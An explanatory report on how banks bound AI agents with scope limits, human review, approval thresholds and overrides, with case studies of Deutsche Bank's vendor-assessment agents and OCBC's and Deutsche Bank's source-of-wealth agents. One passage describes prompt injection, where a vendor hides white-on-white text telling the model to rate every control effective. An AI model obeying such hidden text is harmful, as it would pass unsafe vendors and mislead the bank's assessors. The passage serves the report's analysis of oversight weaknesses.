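# AI agents in financial services under human review and override

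## AI agents in banks and the controls that bound them

An AI agent uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, drawing on tools or data sources. Banks and insurers now use agents for office work that used to take an employee hours of reading, such as checking a supplier's documents, tracing where a client's money came from or preparing a loan file. In most of these uses, the agent gathers material and often proposes an answer, which an employee with decision-making authority then accepts, changes or rejects.

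### One payment alert, handled three ways

Banks used AI long before agents existed, and one task can show how agents differ from earlier AI. Suppose a customer tries to send £4,800 to an account she has never paid. The bank holds the payment, and somebody has to decide whether to release it or treat it as likely fraud.

In fraud detection, a scoring model is a statistical model that developers fit to past payments known to be honest or fraudulent. It takes a fixed set of inputs (the amount, the hour, the age of the payee's account) and returns one number, say 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule then holds every payment that scores above 0.85. The model only produces the score, so a fraud analyst has to open the records and investigate by hand. S&P Global, the ratings and data company, found in a report with 2025 data that this older kind of machine learning was still central to many financial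 firms' AI projects.

A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language. An analyst can paste in a customer's recent payments and ask for a summary, or ask what an invoice scam usually looks like. The chatbot responds only when asked, and the analyst decides which records matter. Customer-facing chatbots work in much the same way, and most banks pass complex queries on to staff, according to S&P Global.

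An agent starts with a goal, such as preparing a payment alert for a decision. It might pull a year of the customer's payments, check the payee against earlier fraud reports, find a note that she phoned last week about a new kitchen, open the builder's invoice and write up the case with a recommendation to release the payment. If the payee had appeared in a fraud report, the agent might have gone on to look for other customers who had paid the same account. It chooses each step based on what it found in the last one, rather than following a sequence written in advance. If the bank gives it the means, it can also release the payment.

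The errors also differ. A score can be wrong, but it is one number, and the bank can measure its error rate over a million payments. If an agent misreads a digit of the payee's account number early on, it will check the wrong account, find a clean history, and base every later step on that mistake. The finished note will read as smoothly as a correct one, so a reviewer who sees only the note has little chance of catching the error.

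In *From tools to agents*, Deutsche Bank describes how three AI agents work in sequence on its vendor assessments and propose an outcome, and a trained assessor makes the decision. The bank also compares older AI with a satnav, which shows the route, and an agent with a self-driving car, which drives it. That comparison implies more autonomy than the vendor assessment agents have.

Those three agents form a multi-agent system, in which several agents with separate roles pass work to one another. They are also an example of bounded deployment, the use of agents for a defined task with fixed limits on their data, tools, permitted actions and amounts. Dividing work among agents does not itself impose such limits, so ten agents with unrestricted access to a bank's systems would be a multi-agent system but not a bounded deployment.

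### Four controls

Banks and insurers bound their agents with some mixture of four controls.

Before an agent starts, the bank decides which data it can read, which tools it can use and which actions it can take. A payment agent might have read access to one customer's account, no access to email, and permission to hold a payment but not to release one. A limit written only in the agent's instructions holds only while the model follows them, whereas an agent whose login has no rights to the release function cannot release a payment. Some firms rule out a whole class of action, such as JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, which do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网财经 that draws on a Financial Times report.

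Under human review, a trained employee called the human assessor checks the agent's proposal before it takes effect. The assessor is responsible for the decision and holds the decision right, the formal authority to make it final.

An approval threshold is a set limit above which an action needs human approval. It can be an amount. For example, a payment agent might release payments of up to £500 and pass larger ones to an analyst. It can also be a risk rating, and some supervisors sort AI uses into risk tiers for a similar purpose. Passing a case to a human in this way is called escalation, as is an analyst passing a difficult case to someone more senior.

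A human overrides an agent by rejecting or replacing what it proposed or did. Overriding a proposal takes little more than time. Overriding an action requires a way to stop the agent and a way to undo what it has done, and some actions can't be undone. A bank can reopen an alert that an agent closed by mistake, but it usually can't recover an instant payment to a fraudster. Institutions can also measure the override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers change or reject. A low rate is hard to interpret because it could result from an accurate agent or from automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

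A firm can have one of these controls and lack the others. An agent that only sorts alerts into queues has a narrow scope, but nobody reviews its sorting before it takes effect. An agent with access to every customer file may have a careful assessor reviewing its work but no limits on its scope. The assessor sees the finished note but perhaps not the forty files the agent opened to write it, and by then any breach of confidentiality has already happened. A bank could let an agent release payments under £500 with no way to recall them, which is a threshold without a working override. A threshold does bring review for cases above it, so only cases below it can go unreviewed. A bank could also let the agent act on every alert, whatever the amount, and give a supervisor a switch to turn it off, which is an override without a threshold.

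Survey data suggest that controls on agents are similarly uneven. For *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), the consulting firm EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, across all sectors. Of these respondents, 65% could halt an agent or revoke its access at once, but only 52% monitored most or all of their agents live. At least one organisation in eight could therefore stop an agent but did not monitor most of its agents closely enough to know when to do so. Only 6% reported monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. Among organisations whose agents had acted wrongly, 77% of that group stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. EY notes that its findings show correlation, and firms that build better controls may well differ in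 other ways.

HK01 reports in *代理型AI席捲金融業* that Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission wants firms to define what data an AI application can access and which actions it may take, and to keep effective means to monitor it and intervene. The regulator wants the strength of these controls to match the application's permissions and potential impact, and does not require a human to approve every output or action.

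### Four steps of autonomy

Apart from these controls, agents differ in how much they do before a human has to act. These differences fall roughly into four steps, shown here on the same payment alert.

1. **The agent drafts.** It collects the records and writes a summary with no recommendation. The analyst forms a view and releases or blocks the payment herself.
2. **The agent proposes a decision.** The summary now ends with "release" and the reasons for it. The analyst accepts, edits or rejects the proposal, and carries out whatever she decides.
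3. **The agent acts after approval.** The analyst approves, and the agent releases the payment, closes the alert and writes to the customer.
4. **The agent acts within limits while a human monitors.** It releases payments below a set amount without asking. The analyst watches a dashboard or checks a sample, and can stop the agent or reverse what it did where reversal is possible.

When the agent proposes a decision as well as drafting the note, the analyst judges a verdict instead of reaching her own, even though the proposal may add only a line to the note. When the agent also carries out the decision, its action may not match the description she approved. She may approve releasing money to the builder while the agent, still working from the digit it misread, sends it to somebody else.

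Human in the loop means that nothing an agent does takes effect until a human approves it. This covers agents that draft, propose or act after approval. Human on the loop means that the agent acts while a human monitors it and can stop or reverse its actions. If the human is not paying attention, a payment that needs approval is delayed, while one that is only monitored goes out even if it contains an error. A single agent can work under both arrangements. With a £500 threshold, for example, an analyst approves payments above that amount before they go out and monitors those below it.

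Neither term measures how good the review is. An assessor who clears 300 cases in a working day has about 90 seconds for each, yet she counts as in the loop just as much as one who spends an hour on each. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that industry participants see established control concepts under strain as generative and agentic systems move into firms' core processes. Volume is an obvious source of that strain, because an agent can prepare cases far faster than people can read them.

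### Older rules for delegated work

Banks already had most of the controls they use for AI agents. In a speech published on 11 November 2026, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued that AI agents may bring a "new age of delegation" but that delegation is old, and so is the risk that the delegate's aims drift from those of the person who delegated. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises the speech. Financial institutions have long relied on employees who commit other people's money, and they have three standing arrangements for controlling that risk.

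Delegated authority limits set out in writing who may commit the bank, to what, and up to what amount. A branch manager might approve loans up to £50,000 and a regional credit officer up to £500,000, with a committee deciding anything larger. The limits attach to named roles, and the bank can withdraw the authority. An approval threshold for an AI agent works the same way and adds a level below the existing ones.

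Banks also require one person to prepare a transaction and another to approve it, a control known as the four-eyes principle or maker-checker. The standard warning is Barings, a London merchant bank where Nick Leeson ran both the trading desk and the settlement office of the Singapore futures business. This let him hide his losses from the people who should have caught them, and the bank collapsed in 1995. When an agent proposes and an assessor decides, the agent is the maker and the assessor is the checker.

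The three lines of defence divide responsibility for risk across the institution. The business units that take risks also manage them day to day. Risk and compliance staff set the rules and challenge the business. Internal audit, which reports to the board, tests whether both are doing their jobs. For the payment agent, the fraud team and its assessors are responsible for the decisions, and risk and compliance staff set or challenge the agent's limits. Auditors later pull cases from the audit trail, which records the information the agent received, what it proposed and did, and who approved it.

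Controls designed for bank staff fit AI agents imperfectly. A branch manager who exceeds her limit can lose her job, but an agent cannot be held accountable, so somebody else has to be responsible for the authority it exercises. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports the position of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers, whether they built the system or bought it. The separation of maker and checker also weakens if the checker knows the case only through the maker's summary. Using a second agent as the checker may help less than it appears to, particularly if both agents run on the same language model and tend to misread the same documents.

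### How widely financial firms use agents

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the FCA and published on 26 October, drew responses from 196 firms. Of these, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

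Firms could report more than one level of autonomy. The share that used agents for decision support, which includes both drafting and proposing, was also 80%, so practically every firm with agents had some at this level. Some 46% had systems that execute actions within predefined rules. This is close to acting within limits, although the category doesn't specify whether anybody is monitoring. Agents that need human approval for certain actions, and so have an approval threshold, were reported by 22%. Only 2% of firms, or about two of the 105, reported agents with broad autonomy, which go beyond all four steps because they start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

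Most use is internal. Productivity and coding agents were the most common types, while 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers. Even with plans for the coming year included, no more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. These figures are self-reported and describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Large firms are heavily represented in the wider survey, where the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all AI systems reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

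Other surveys give very different figures. HK01 reports that the Hong Kong regulator surveyed 20 large institutions in July and August 2026 and found that 30% used agentic AI in their operations and 25% were running pilots. Banking Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The 93% is consistent with the British 2% only if the two surveys define autonomy differently. An agent that closes routine alerts under fixed rules is autonomous under a loose definition but falls well short of "broad autonomy" as the Bank of England defines it.

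*The Mills Review*, published by the FCA, describes firms moving from AI systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. This trend is clearer than the current level of autonomy, but in the British data the most common arrangement is still for the agent to recommend an action and a person to decide and act.

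## Deutsche Bank's third-party risk assessments

Banks pay outside companies to do much of their work, such as running data centres, hosting software, printing statements and storing records. When one of these companies fails, the bank's customers may lose access to their money or have their data exposed. Third-party risk management covers the checks a financial institution makes on its vendors before and during a contract. In a vendor assessment, an employee compares the vendor's documents with the bank's list of requirements and decides whether the vendor meets each one.

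Boaretto and Pasini (2025), who work in Deutsche Bank's internal audit function, counted more than 500 third-party services at the bank's Italian business in 2024, about 400 of them from outside the group. Their paper, *An Innovative and Effective Approach on Third Parties Auditing (featuring AI)*, also cites a Bank of Italy finding that third-party providers played a part in half of cyber and operational incidents.

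Since December 2025 Deutsche Bank has used its three vendor assessment agents, a system called TPRM AI, for part of this work.

### Why the bank answers for its vendors

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU regulation on how financial firms manage their information and communication technology (ICT). It has applied since 17 January 2025, according to Mondo Visione's *The EBA Amends Its Guidelines On ICT And Security Risk Management Measures*. DORA covers banks, insurers, investment firms and trading venues. It makes a firm's management body responsible for the firm's ICT risk arrangements, according to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*.

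Under Article 28 of DORA, a firm that uses outside ICT services to run its business "shall, at all times, remain fully responsible" for its obligations under DORA and financial services law (Council of the EU, 2022). A bank might sue a cloud provider that loses its records, but it can't shift its responsibility to its supervisor onto the provider.

Some vendors have resisted DORA's requirements. EIOPA's *3501* (2026), an official answer from the EU's insurance and pensions authority, concerns a financial firm that wanted to buy ICT services from a mobile network operator. The operator already fell under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, and questioned whether DORA's contract terms and requests for information applied to it. EIOPA replied that a financial firm cannot delegate its DORA obligations and that the operator's status under NIS2 does not change them.

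DORA also requires a firm, before it signs a contract, to determine whether the service supports a critical or important function, identify the risks (including overdependence on one provider), check for conflicts of interest and carry out due diligence on the provider. The firm may only contract with providers that meet appropriate information security standards. If the function is critical or important, the contract must require the provider to test its contingency plans and must give the firm unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The firm also needs a tested plan for leaving the provider without disrupting its own business.

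These articles let the bank decide how to read a vendor's evidence. It may use an agent, but it remains responsible if the agent misses something. If an outside supplier provides the language model behind the agents, that supplier is likely also an ICT vendor that the bank has to assess under the same rules.

The amount of reading will probably grow. On 18 September 2026 the European Banking Authority published final guidelines on vendors of non-ICT services. Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026) says they cover almost any such service that a firm buys on a recurring basis to support a function, whereas the 2019 guidelines they replace covered only outsourcing, meaning work the firm would otherwise do itself. The authority has not yet set the date when the new guidelines will apply. After that date, firms will have two years to bring existing contracts for critical or important functions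 into line, according to Mondaq's *Third-party Risk Management*.

### The evidence a vendor submits

Deutsche Bank first rates the risk of a vendor's service internally, and that rating determines which controls the vendor must provide evidence for. A control is a safeguard the vendor should have in place, such as a tested recovery plan. Deutsche Bank's *Third Party Control Obligations* (2024) lists controls in eleven areas, from financial crime to subcontractors. Vendors upload their evidence to dbTPRM, a portal the bank introduced in 2023.

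Business continuity, the ability to keep a service running through a disruption, is one of those areas and has five controls. The vendor needs a crisis management organisation, a continuity plan, a test of that plan, a call tree (a list of who phones whom in an emergency) and staff training. The bank sets four conditions for the test:

- The vendor has tested all the plan's recovery strategies in practice.
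- It has documented roles and responsibilities for the test.
- It has documented the results.
- It ran the test within the last 12 months.

These conditions are specific enough for a language model to look for. A quick reader could miss a problem, because a recent and well-documented test can still fail to meet them if it left out one strategy.

In its answers to vendors' questions, Deutsche Bank says it sometimes accepts an attestation, the vendor's own statement that a control exists, instead of a document. A vendor with very sensitive evidence may be able to show it by screen sharing, which presumably leaves the agents no file to read. The bank can also reuse a control it has already rated effective. This saves everyone work, but a wrong rating can carry over into later assessments without anyone rereading the evidence.

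### One continuity file through the three agents

The example below follows the sequence Deutsche Bank describes. An invented vendor that stores scanned customer contracts for the bank has uploaded six documents, including its continuity plan and the report on its latest test.

The first agent retrieves the control questions that apply to the service, which might include whether the vendor has tested all its recovery strategies in practice in the last 12 months. If the agent leaves out the question about the call tree, the other agents will answer the remaining questions, and the finished assessment will look complete unless the assessor knows how many questions to expect.

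The second agent reads the vendor's documents and drafts an answer to each question. On page 14 of the plan, it finds the sentence "Recovery strategies are tested every year." The test report has a date in March and a table of results. In its draft answer, the agent writes that the vendor tested its recovery strategies in March and documented the results.

The third agent turns the drafts into proposed outcomes and cites the passages that support them. For the test control, it proposes "effective" and cites page 14 of the plan and the table in the report. This agent will repeat any misreading in the draft answers if it works only from them, but it might notice the mistake if it goes back to the documents.

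The assessor then receives the proposal and makes the decision. If she accepts it, the control counts as effective. She can edit it, perhaps by keeping the rating and adding a note that the next test is due in March. She can also override it, rate the control as not effective and ask the vendor for more evidence.

The assessor's rating can inform decisions by senior management. The audit checklist that Boaretto and Pasini present for Deutsche Bank's Italian subsidiary includes approval thresholds for outsourcing contracts. The subsidiary's management board approves every contract for a critical or important function, whatever its price. It also approves other contracts worth at least €500,000 a year or €5 million in total, while two board members can approve anything smaller. Board members are unlikely to read a vendor's test report themselves, so they may well miss any mistake that the assessor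 missed.

### The time saved

Deutsche Bank reports its own figures for TPRM AI in an article by Steve Jack. Reading one document by hand takes about 30 minutes, while the system analyses up to five in under two minutes. For a set of continuity files, the total time fell from about three hours to about 30 minutes, including human validation.

The continuity figure, a sixfold gain, is the better guide to what the bank saves because it includes the assessor's time as well as the system's. The first comparison implies that the system is about 75 times faster, since five documents would take a person two and a half hours, but it compares a person's complete review with only the machine's part of the work.

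That gain also limits how closely anybody can check. At 30 minutes a document, three hours covers six documents. If the agents take two or three minutes to process them, the assessor has about 27 minutes left, or roughly four and a half minutes per document. Some of the saving comes from less searching and typing, without lowering quality. The rest probably comes from pages she no longer reads, where she relies on the agents to notice anything that matters.

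### Errors that remain after review

The accuracy of the final decisions depends on the reviewer as well as the agents, and a short formula shows how the two combine. Let *e* be the share of the agents' proposals that are wrong. Let *d* be the share of those wrong proposals that the reviewer detects and corrects, and *f* the share of correct proposals that she wrongly changes. Then:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

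The first term counts the agents' errors that get past the reviewer, and the second counts the errors that she adds.

For example, if the agents make 1,000 proposals with *e* = 10%, *d* = 70% and *f* = 2%, they get 100 wrong. The reviewer catches 70 of these and misses 30. She also changes 2% of the 900 correct proposals, which adds 18 errors. That leaves 48 errors, or 4.8%, so her review cuts the error rate by about half.

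The benefit shrinks as her detection rate falls. In this table *e* and *f* stay the same:

| Detection rate *d* | Agents' errors missed | Errors the reviewer adds | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 70% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| 18% | 8.2% | 1.8% | 10.0% |

Every ten-point drop in the detection rate *d* adds one point to the final error rate. When *d* is 18%, the reviewer adds as many errors as she removes, which leaves the error rate at 10%. Accepting every proposal unread gives the same error rate, because *d* and *f* are then both zero.

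Review also becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as the agents improve. Suppose they get only 2% of proposals wrong and the reviewer performs as before. She misses errors in 0.6% of proposals and adds errors to nearly 2%, for a final error rate of about 2.6%, which is worse than the agents' own. She would have to catch 98% of their errors just to keep the error rate at 2%. Review could still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are much more serious than the ones she adds.

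All these rates are illustrative, though researchers have measured detection rates in experiments on other tasks. To use the formula on its own assessments, a bank needs a set of files for which it knows the right answers.

### What the 90% accuracy figure measures

Deutsche Bank puts the accuracy of TPRM AI at about 90%, benchmarked against human validation. Whether this means *e* = 10% depends on how the humans did the validation.

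One way is for assessors to judge a set of files without seeing the agents' proposals, so that the agents don't influence the answers used to grade them. The bank then compares the two sets of answers. The comparison is still imperfect because assessors also make mistakes. If an assessor and the agents miss the same gap, the bank counts the agents' wrong answer as correct, and if only the assessor misses it, the bank counts the agents' correct answer as wrong.

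The other way is to show assessors the proposals and measure the share they leave unchanged. This acceptance rate equals one minus the override rate, which in the formula's terms is *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*. With the values from the first example, the override rate is 8.8%, so the agents would score 91.2%, close to their true accuracy of 90%.

Suppose instead that the agents get 20% of proposals wrong and the reviewer catches only 36% of those errors, while *f* stays at 2%. The override rate is again 8.8%, and the measured accuracy is again 91.2%. But the agents' true accuracy is 80%, and the final error rate is 14.4%, three times the 4.8% in the first example.

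The bank has not published its override rate. Readers could learn little from it without a blind check, in which a second assessor judges a sample of files without seeing the proposal or the first assessor's decision.

An overall accuracy figure also depends on how many of the vendors' controls meet the requirements. If 90 out of 100 controls are sound, a program that rates every control effective without reading any documents is 90% accurate, but it misses all 10 deficient controls, which the assessment is meant to find. Judging TPRM AI properly would require two rates, the share of sound controls it rates effective and the share of deficient controls it rates ineffective.

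The bank has not published how its errors split between wrong passes and wrong fails, which have very different consequences. A vendor has good reason to contest a wrong fail and send more evidence, so the bank loses some hours but the mistake is usually found. Vendors have no reason to contest a wrong pass, and the error may stay hidden until an auditor visits or a flood shuts down the data centre.

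Suppose a wrong pass costs 50 times as much as a wrong fail, and a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 ratings. If 10 of the errors are wrong passes and 90 are wrong fails, they cost 590 units, where one unit is the cost of a wrong fail. If those counts are reversed, the errors cost 4,510 units, more than seven times as much, although the system is still 90% accurate. The ratio of 50 is invented, but even a much smaller one would leave a wide gap.

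It is unclear what the 90% measures. If it refers to single controls and errors are independent, the chance that all five continuity controls are rated correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%. With the illustration's 4.8% error rate after review, the chance rises to about 78%, so about a fifth of continuity files would still contain at least one wrong rating. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult files, so the true share of files with no errors would probably be higher.

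Deutsche Bank asks for more detail when a vendor supplies the model. Its control obligations require the vendor to provide test results, or access so the bank's own validators can run tests, along with the model's assumptions, limitations and weaknesses. A single accuracy figure would not meet these requirements. The bank may well hold the same information on TPRM AI internally.

### What a citation leaves out

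The assessor relies mainly on citations to check a proposal quickly. She can open the cited passage, confirm that it exists and judge whether it supports the answer. This catches passages the model made up and often those it misread. She will probably also see from the page if a cited test report covers a different service.

In the invented file, page 14 of the plan contains the cited sentence about yearly tests, and the report contains the cited table of results from March. But in an annex on page 22 of the report, the vendor notes that it postponed the switch to its second data centre until the autumn. The switch is one of the vendor's recovery strategies, and the bank requires a practical test of all of them, so the control should fail. An assessor who checks only the cited passages will find them accurate and wrongly accept the proposal.

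She could only have caught the error by reading the annex, and nothing in the proposal would have led her there. A citation supports the answer the agent chose, but it doesn't show whether the agent looked for or found contrary evidence. An agent also can't cite a test the vendor never ran, so the assessor has to notice that four strategies appear in the plan and only three in the table.

A bank could reduce this risk by having the agents list every recovery strategy in the plan beside its test result, so that a missing result shows up as an empty cell. It could also have an agent search for passages that count against the proposed outcome. A second agent can repeat the first one's misreadings, so occasional full readings by a person would still be useful, though they would use up some of the time saved.

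The vendor also writes most of the evidence and wants to pass the assessment. Where a language model reads the evidence, a dishonest vendor could hide an instruction in white text on a white page, telling the model to rate every control effective. This is known as prompt injection, and an assessor who opens only the cited passages is unlikely to see the hidden text.

### Documents and live tests

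Even a perfect reading of a vendor's documents does not show whether they are true. Auditors distinguish between a control's design (whether it would work if people followed it) and its operating effectiveness (whether it works in practice). A password policy is evidence of design, but to test how it operates, an auditor might pick 20 of the vendor's former employees and check whether their accounts are still active.

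Deutsche Bank's own auditors had found this gap before TPRM AI came into use. Boaretto and Pasini report that vendors' IT security controls repeatedly fell below the bank's minimum requirements, especially in managing privileged accounts (those with administrator rights) and known security weaknesses. They also found that the employees responsible for a vendor's service relied too much on the vendor's own attestations, and that many business lines managing vendors had limited knowledge of IT security. They advise auditors to listen to the vendor, read the policy and then run a live test.

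The same presentation covers AI for document review in auditing, including a tool that extracts information from vendor contracts. The tool worked on well-standardised contracts but needed improvement on non-standard ones and those in languages other than English. The auditors thought AI analysis of vendors' documents more broadly might work well for testing design, but had yet to explore it for operating effectiveness. These findings are from May 2025 and concern audit tools rather than TPRM AI, but TPRM AI also works from documents and has the same limit.

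Human assessors already faced that limit when they read every page themselves. With the agents, each continuity file takes about two and a half hours less, by the bank's figures, and an assessor could spend part of that time on a video call watching the vendor restore a backup. If the bank uses all the time to get through more files, its assessments will be faster but will rest on the same kind of evidence as before.

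### The bank's 2024 principle of human approval

TPRM AI fits a rule that the bank stated before the system existed. In August 2024 Bernd Leukert, then the board member in charge of technology, told Mint that Deutsche Bank always has humans in the loop and that a person reviews and approves all content generated by large language models before release. He said that even prototypes had to pass the bank's controls before going into production.

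The assessor's decision satisfies this rule in form, since no proposal becomes final without her. But her approval is a weaker check on a proposed rating than on some other kinds of work. If a model drafts a letter to a client whose affairs the reviewer knows well, she can check the whole letter. A proposed rating may be only a few lines long, but whether it is right depends on six documents that the assessor has mostly not read, so she can approve it after reviewing only a small part of the evidence.

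The rule is also hard to apply to every use Leukert mentioned. In the same interview, he described chatbots that can take a report of a lost credit card or raise a credit limit with minimal human intervention. Nobody can approve each reply in a live chat before the customer sees it, so either these chatbots fall outside the rule or the testing he said they undergo before launch counts as the approval. Approving a system before launch would be a much looser control than approving each result in TPRM AI.

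The bank seems to have kept individual review in at least some of its later deployments for client work. Its agent for checking the origin of private clients' wealth also prepares a preliminary assessment for an employee to review, according to Мінфін's *Deutsche Bank запустив AI-агента, який перевіряє походження статків клієнта* (2026).

The rule would be harder to apply to some of the bank's other plans. *Deutsche Bank casts a cautious eye towards agentic AI*, an article on Risk.net, describes an early project on "AI workers" that could make decisions and act independently. In Reuters' *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*, the bank's new technology chief, Marie-Jeanne Deverdun, describes preparations for agents that deal directly with clients' agents, and an internal platform called ADA for monitoring and controlling the bank's agents. If a person had to approve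 every message between two such agents, the agents could work no faster than that person could read.

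## Checks on where a private client's wealth came from

Private banks manage money for rich people, and anti-money-laundering rules require them to find out how those people became rich. This source-of-wealth check is part of know your customer (KYC), the work a bank does to establish who its customers are and what risk they pose. If a new client transfers $5 million from the sale of a house, the sale explains the deposit, but the bank also has to establish how she could afford the house. If she bought it with bribe money 20 years ago, the sale would make that money look legitimate.

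International standards call for the check on foreign politicians and senior officials, and on other customers who pose a high risk. Private banks have many such customers, so their staff make the check routinely. OCBC of Singapore and Deutsche Bank now have AI agents do much of the research.

### Why the check takes weeks

The relationship manager, the banker who looks after a client, usually starts the file. At Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private banking arm, managers used to read hundreds of pages per client, including tax notices, company filings, property valuations and payslips. Writing the report took 10 days, according to Bank of Singapore (2025). DigFin says private banks also have to examine where clients' businesses are incorporated and any corporate or nominee structures they use (a nominee holds assets in their own name for somebody else). If a client holds wealth through companies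 in three countries, the bank may have to check three company registers, each in a different language.

Compliance staff traditionally begin screening only after the manager submits the client's source-of-wealth information. If the contract for a business the client sold in 2009 is missing, they ask the manager, who asks the client, who may have to request it from a retired lawyer. The median time to open an account at Singapore's private banks is about six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore banks using AI to vet private banking clients, speed up onboarding* (2026). The Monetary Authority of Singapore wants the industry to cut this to a month by the end of 2026.

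Bank of Singapore automated the writing first, introducing the Source of Wealth Assistant (SOWA) in October 2025. SOWA drafts the report from documents that the manager uploads. It also compares the client's claims with benchmarks for salaries and company revenue, which should expose a client who claims to have saved $30 million from a hotel manager's pay. The manager edits the draft and sends it to an internal review team. According to the bank, SOWA cut the writing time from 10 days to one hour. Because the manager still collects the documents, she knows what is in the file and has some idea of what she didn't look for.

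### HELIOS

HELIOS, which OCBC announced on 29 July 2026, takes over part of the collecting as well. The Business Times' *OCBC to use agentic AI to cut wealth onboarding time to* (2026) describes five agents, four of them already in use:

- One researches prospective clients before the bank takes them on.
- One makes a recommendation on onboarding (accepting the client and opening the account) and lists what is still missing from the profile.
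- One looks through prospects' associates for further potential clients.
- One checks the other agents' work for accuracy.
- One will monitor existing clients, and OCBC expects it to be ready by the first half of 2027.

Most of this work happens before the relationship manager meets the client. HELIOS searches in several languages, including Chinese, and gives the manager a report on the client's wealth and credit risk. If the report shows that a business sale is undocumented, the manager can ask for the contract at the first meeting, which saves a round of messages between the client, the manager and compliance.

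According to OCBC (2026), the manager and the internal review teams "maintain ultimate accountability on review, judgment and decision making". But OCBC told The Business Times that the checking agent will verify most of the information and a human will check the rest. A person therefore decides whether to accept the client and is accountable for that decision, but relies largely on facts that only agents have verified.

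The compliance department built HELIOS and now also passes promising prospects to the managers. Jan Ondrus, a professor of information systems at ESSEC Business School, told The Straits Times that this was "genuinely novel" because it makes due diligence a source of new clients. This arrangement also blurs the three lines of defence, since compliance staff may find it harder to reject a client whom their own department recommended. OCBC could reduce this conflict by having some people find prospects and others review them.

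### What OCBC's figures cover

OCBC says that an account now takes 15 business days to open. The Straits Times reports this as a median across all clients, down from more than 30 days. However, Loretta Yuen, OCBC's head of legal and compliance, says in the bank's release that it is "targeting" that median. The figure excludes delays by clients in sending documents. The Business Times gives the earlier figure as an average of more than 30 days, without saying whether these are business days. If they are calendar days, 30 of them contain about 21 business days, and the saving is nearer 30% than 50%.

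The evidence was still limited at the time of the announcement. Over five months, more than 100 relationship managers, a quarter of the total, had started using HELIOS, and they had used it for about 50 clients.

Two other things could shorten the time without making the check faster. If OCBC measures from the first meeting, doing research before that meeting shortens the measured time even if the total work stays the same. Koh Sinyee, a compliance consultant, also told The Straits Times that HELIOS narrows OCBC's focus to prospects the bank is confident it can onboard. Those prospects would probably have moved through the old process quickly too.

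OCBC's competitors report similar gains. DBS says it used AI to halve its onboarding time in the first five months of 2026 and took on 20% more very wealthy clients over the same period. UOB can open an account for a client with a straightforward profile within seven calendar days. All of these figures come from the banks and measure speed, not how often a check missed something.

### Deutsche Bank's agent and the 30% forecast

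Deutsche Bank Private Bank began using its own source-of-wealth agent in Singapore and Hong Kong in early September 2026. Advisers in Dubai use it for accounts booked in Singapore, and the bank plans to extend it to its other wealth management centres. The agent works inside the bank's digital KYC platform and analyses the client's documents and information from approved outside sources. It flags gaps and inconsistencies, then drafts a preliminary assessment for an employee to review. Yiping Li, the private bank's chief operating officer, said tasks can be automated but responsibility stays with employees. Sina's *德银私行推出“智能体AI”财富来源KYC方案，率先落地新加坡、香港* (2026) gives the fullest account of the bank's statement.

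HELIOS can research people who have never spoken to the bank, and even suggests whom to approach, while Deutsche Bank presents its agent as a tool for checking new clients. Deutsche Bank says the agent leaves existing controls unchanged, and has not published a figure for the time saved.

The emerging markets region of Deutsche Bank's private bank, which includes Singapore and Hong Kong, is on track to take on about 30% more clients in 2026 than in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Chinese inflows drive Deutsche Bank’s Hong Kong wealth boom* (2026). Sina calls this a regional forecast based on the business outlook, which is more plausible than Мінфін's claim that the whole increase comes from the new technology. The agent started in September. If the region had opened accounts at its 2025 pace until then, it would have to run 90% above that pace for the last four months to finish the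 year up 30%. The region also hired more than 30 private bankers in 2026 and benefited from Chinese money flowing into Hong Kong.

Whatever causes the growth, somebody has to review the extra files. Suppose a review team has 1,000 hours a year for 100 new clients, or 10 hours each. With 130 clients and the same staff, it has 7.7 hours each, so the agent must save 23% of the review time per client for the team to keep up. If the agent mostly saves the relationship managers' time, the reviewers receive files faster but save little time themselves. Each new client also adds periodic reviews in later years. The new private bankers will bring in clients, which adds to each reviewer's work unless the bank also hires reviewers.

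Deutsche Bank's Private Bank is also starting a worldwide academy to teach employees to work with AI, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *KI-Akademie* (2026). Training might help a reviewer judge a draft, but it won't give her more time to review it.

### What the agent never found

Suppose a Mrs Chan applies for an account and says she made her money by selling a packaging company for $40 million in 2011. The agent finds a newspaper report of the sale, the company's accounts and a tax record, all of which agree. It drafts an assessment that accepts her explanation and notes no adverse information. The reviewer opens every source, finds that each supports the draft, and approves it.

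In 2006, however, a provincial court in mainland China found that the company had bribed an official for a building permit. The judgment spells her surname Chen, as is usual there. The agent did not search that court's records, and nothing in the file suggests that the judgment exists.

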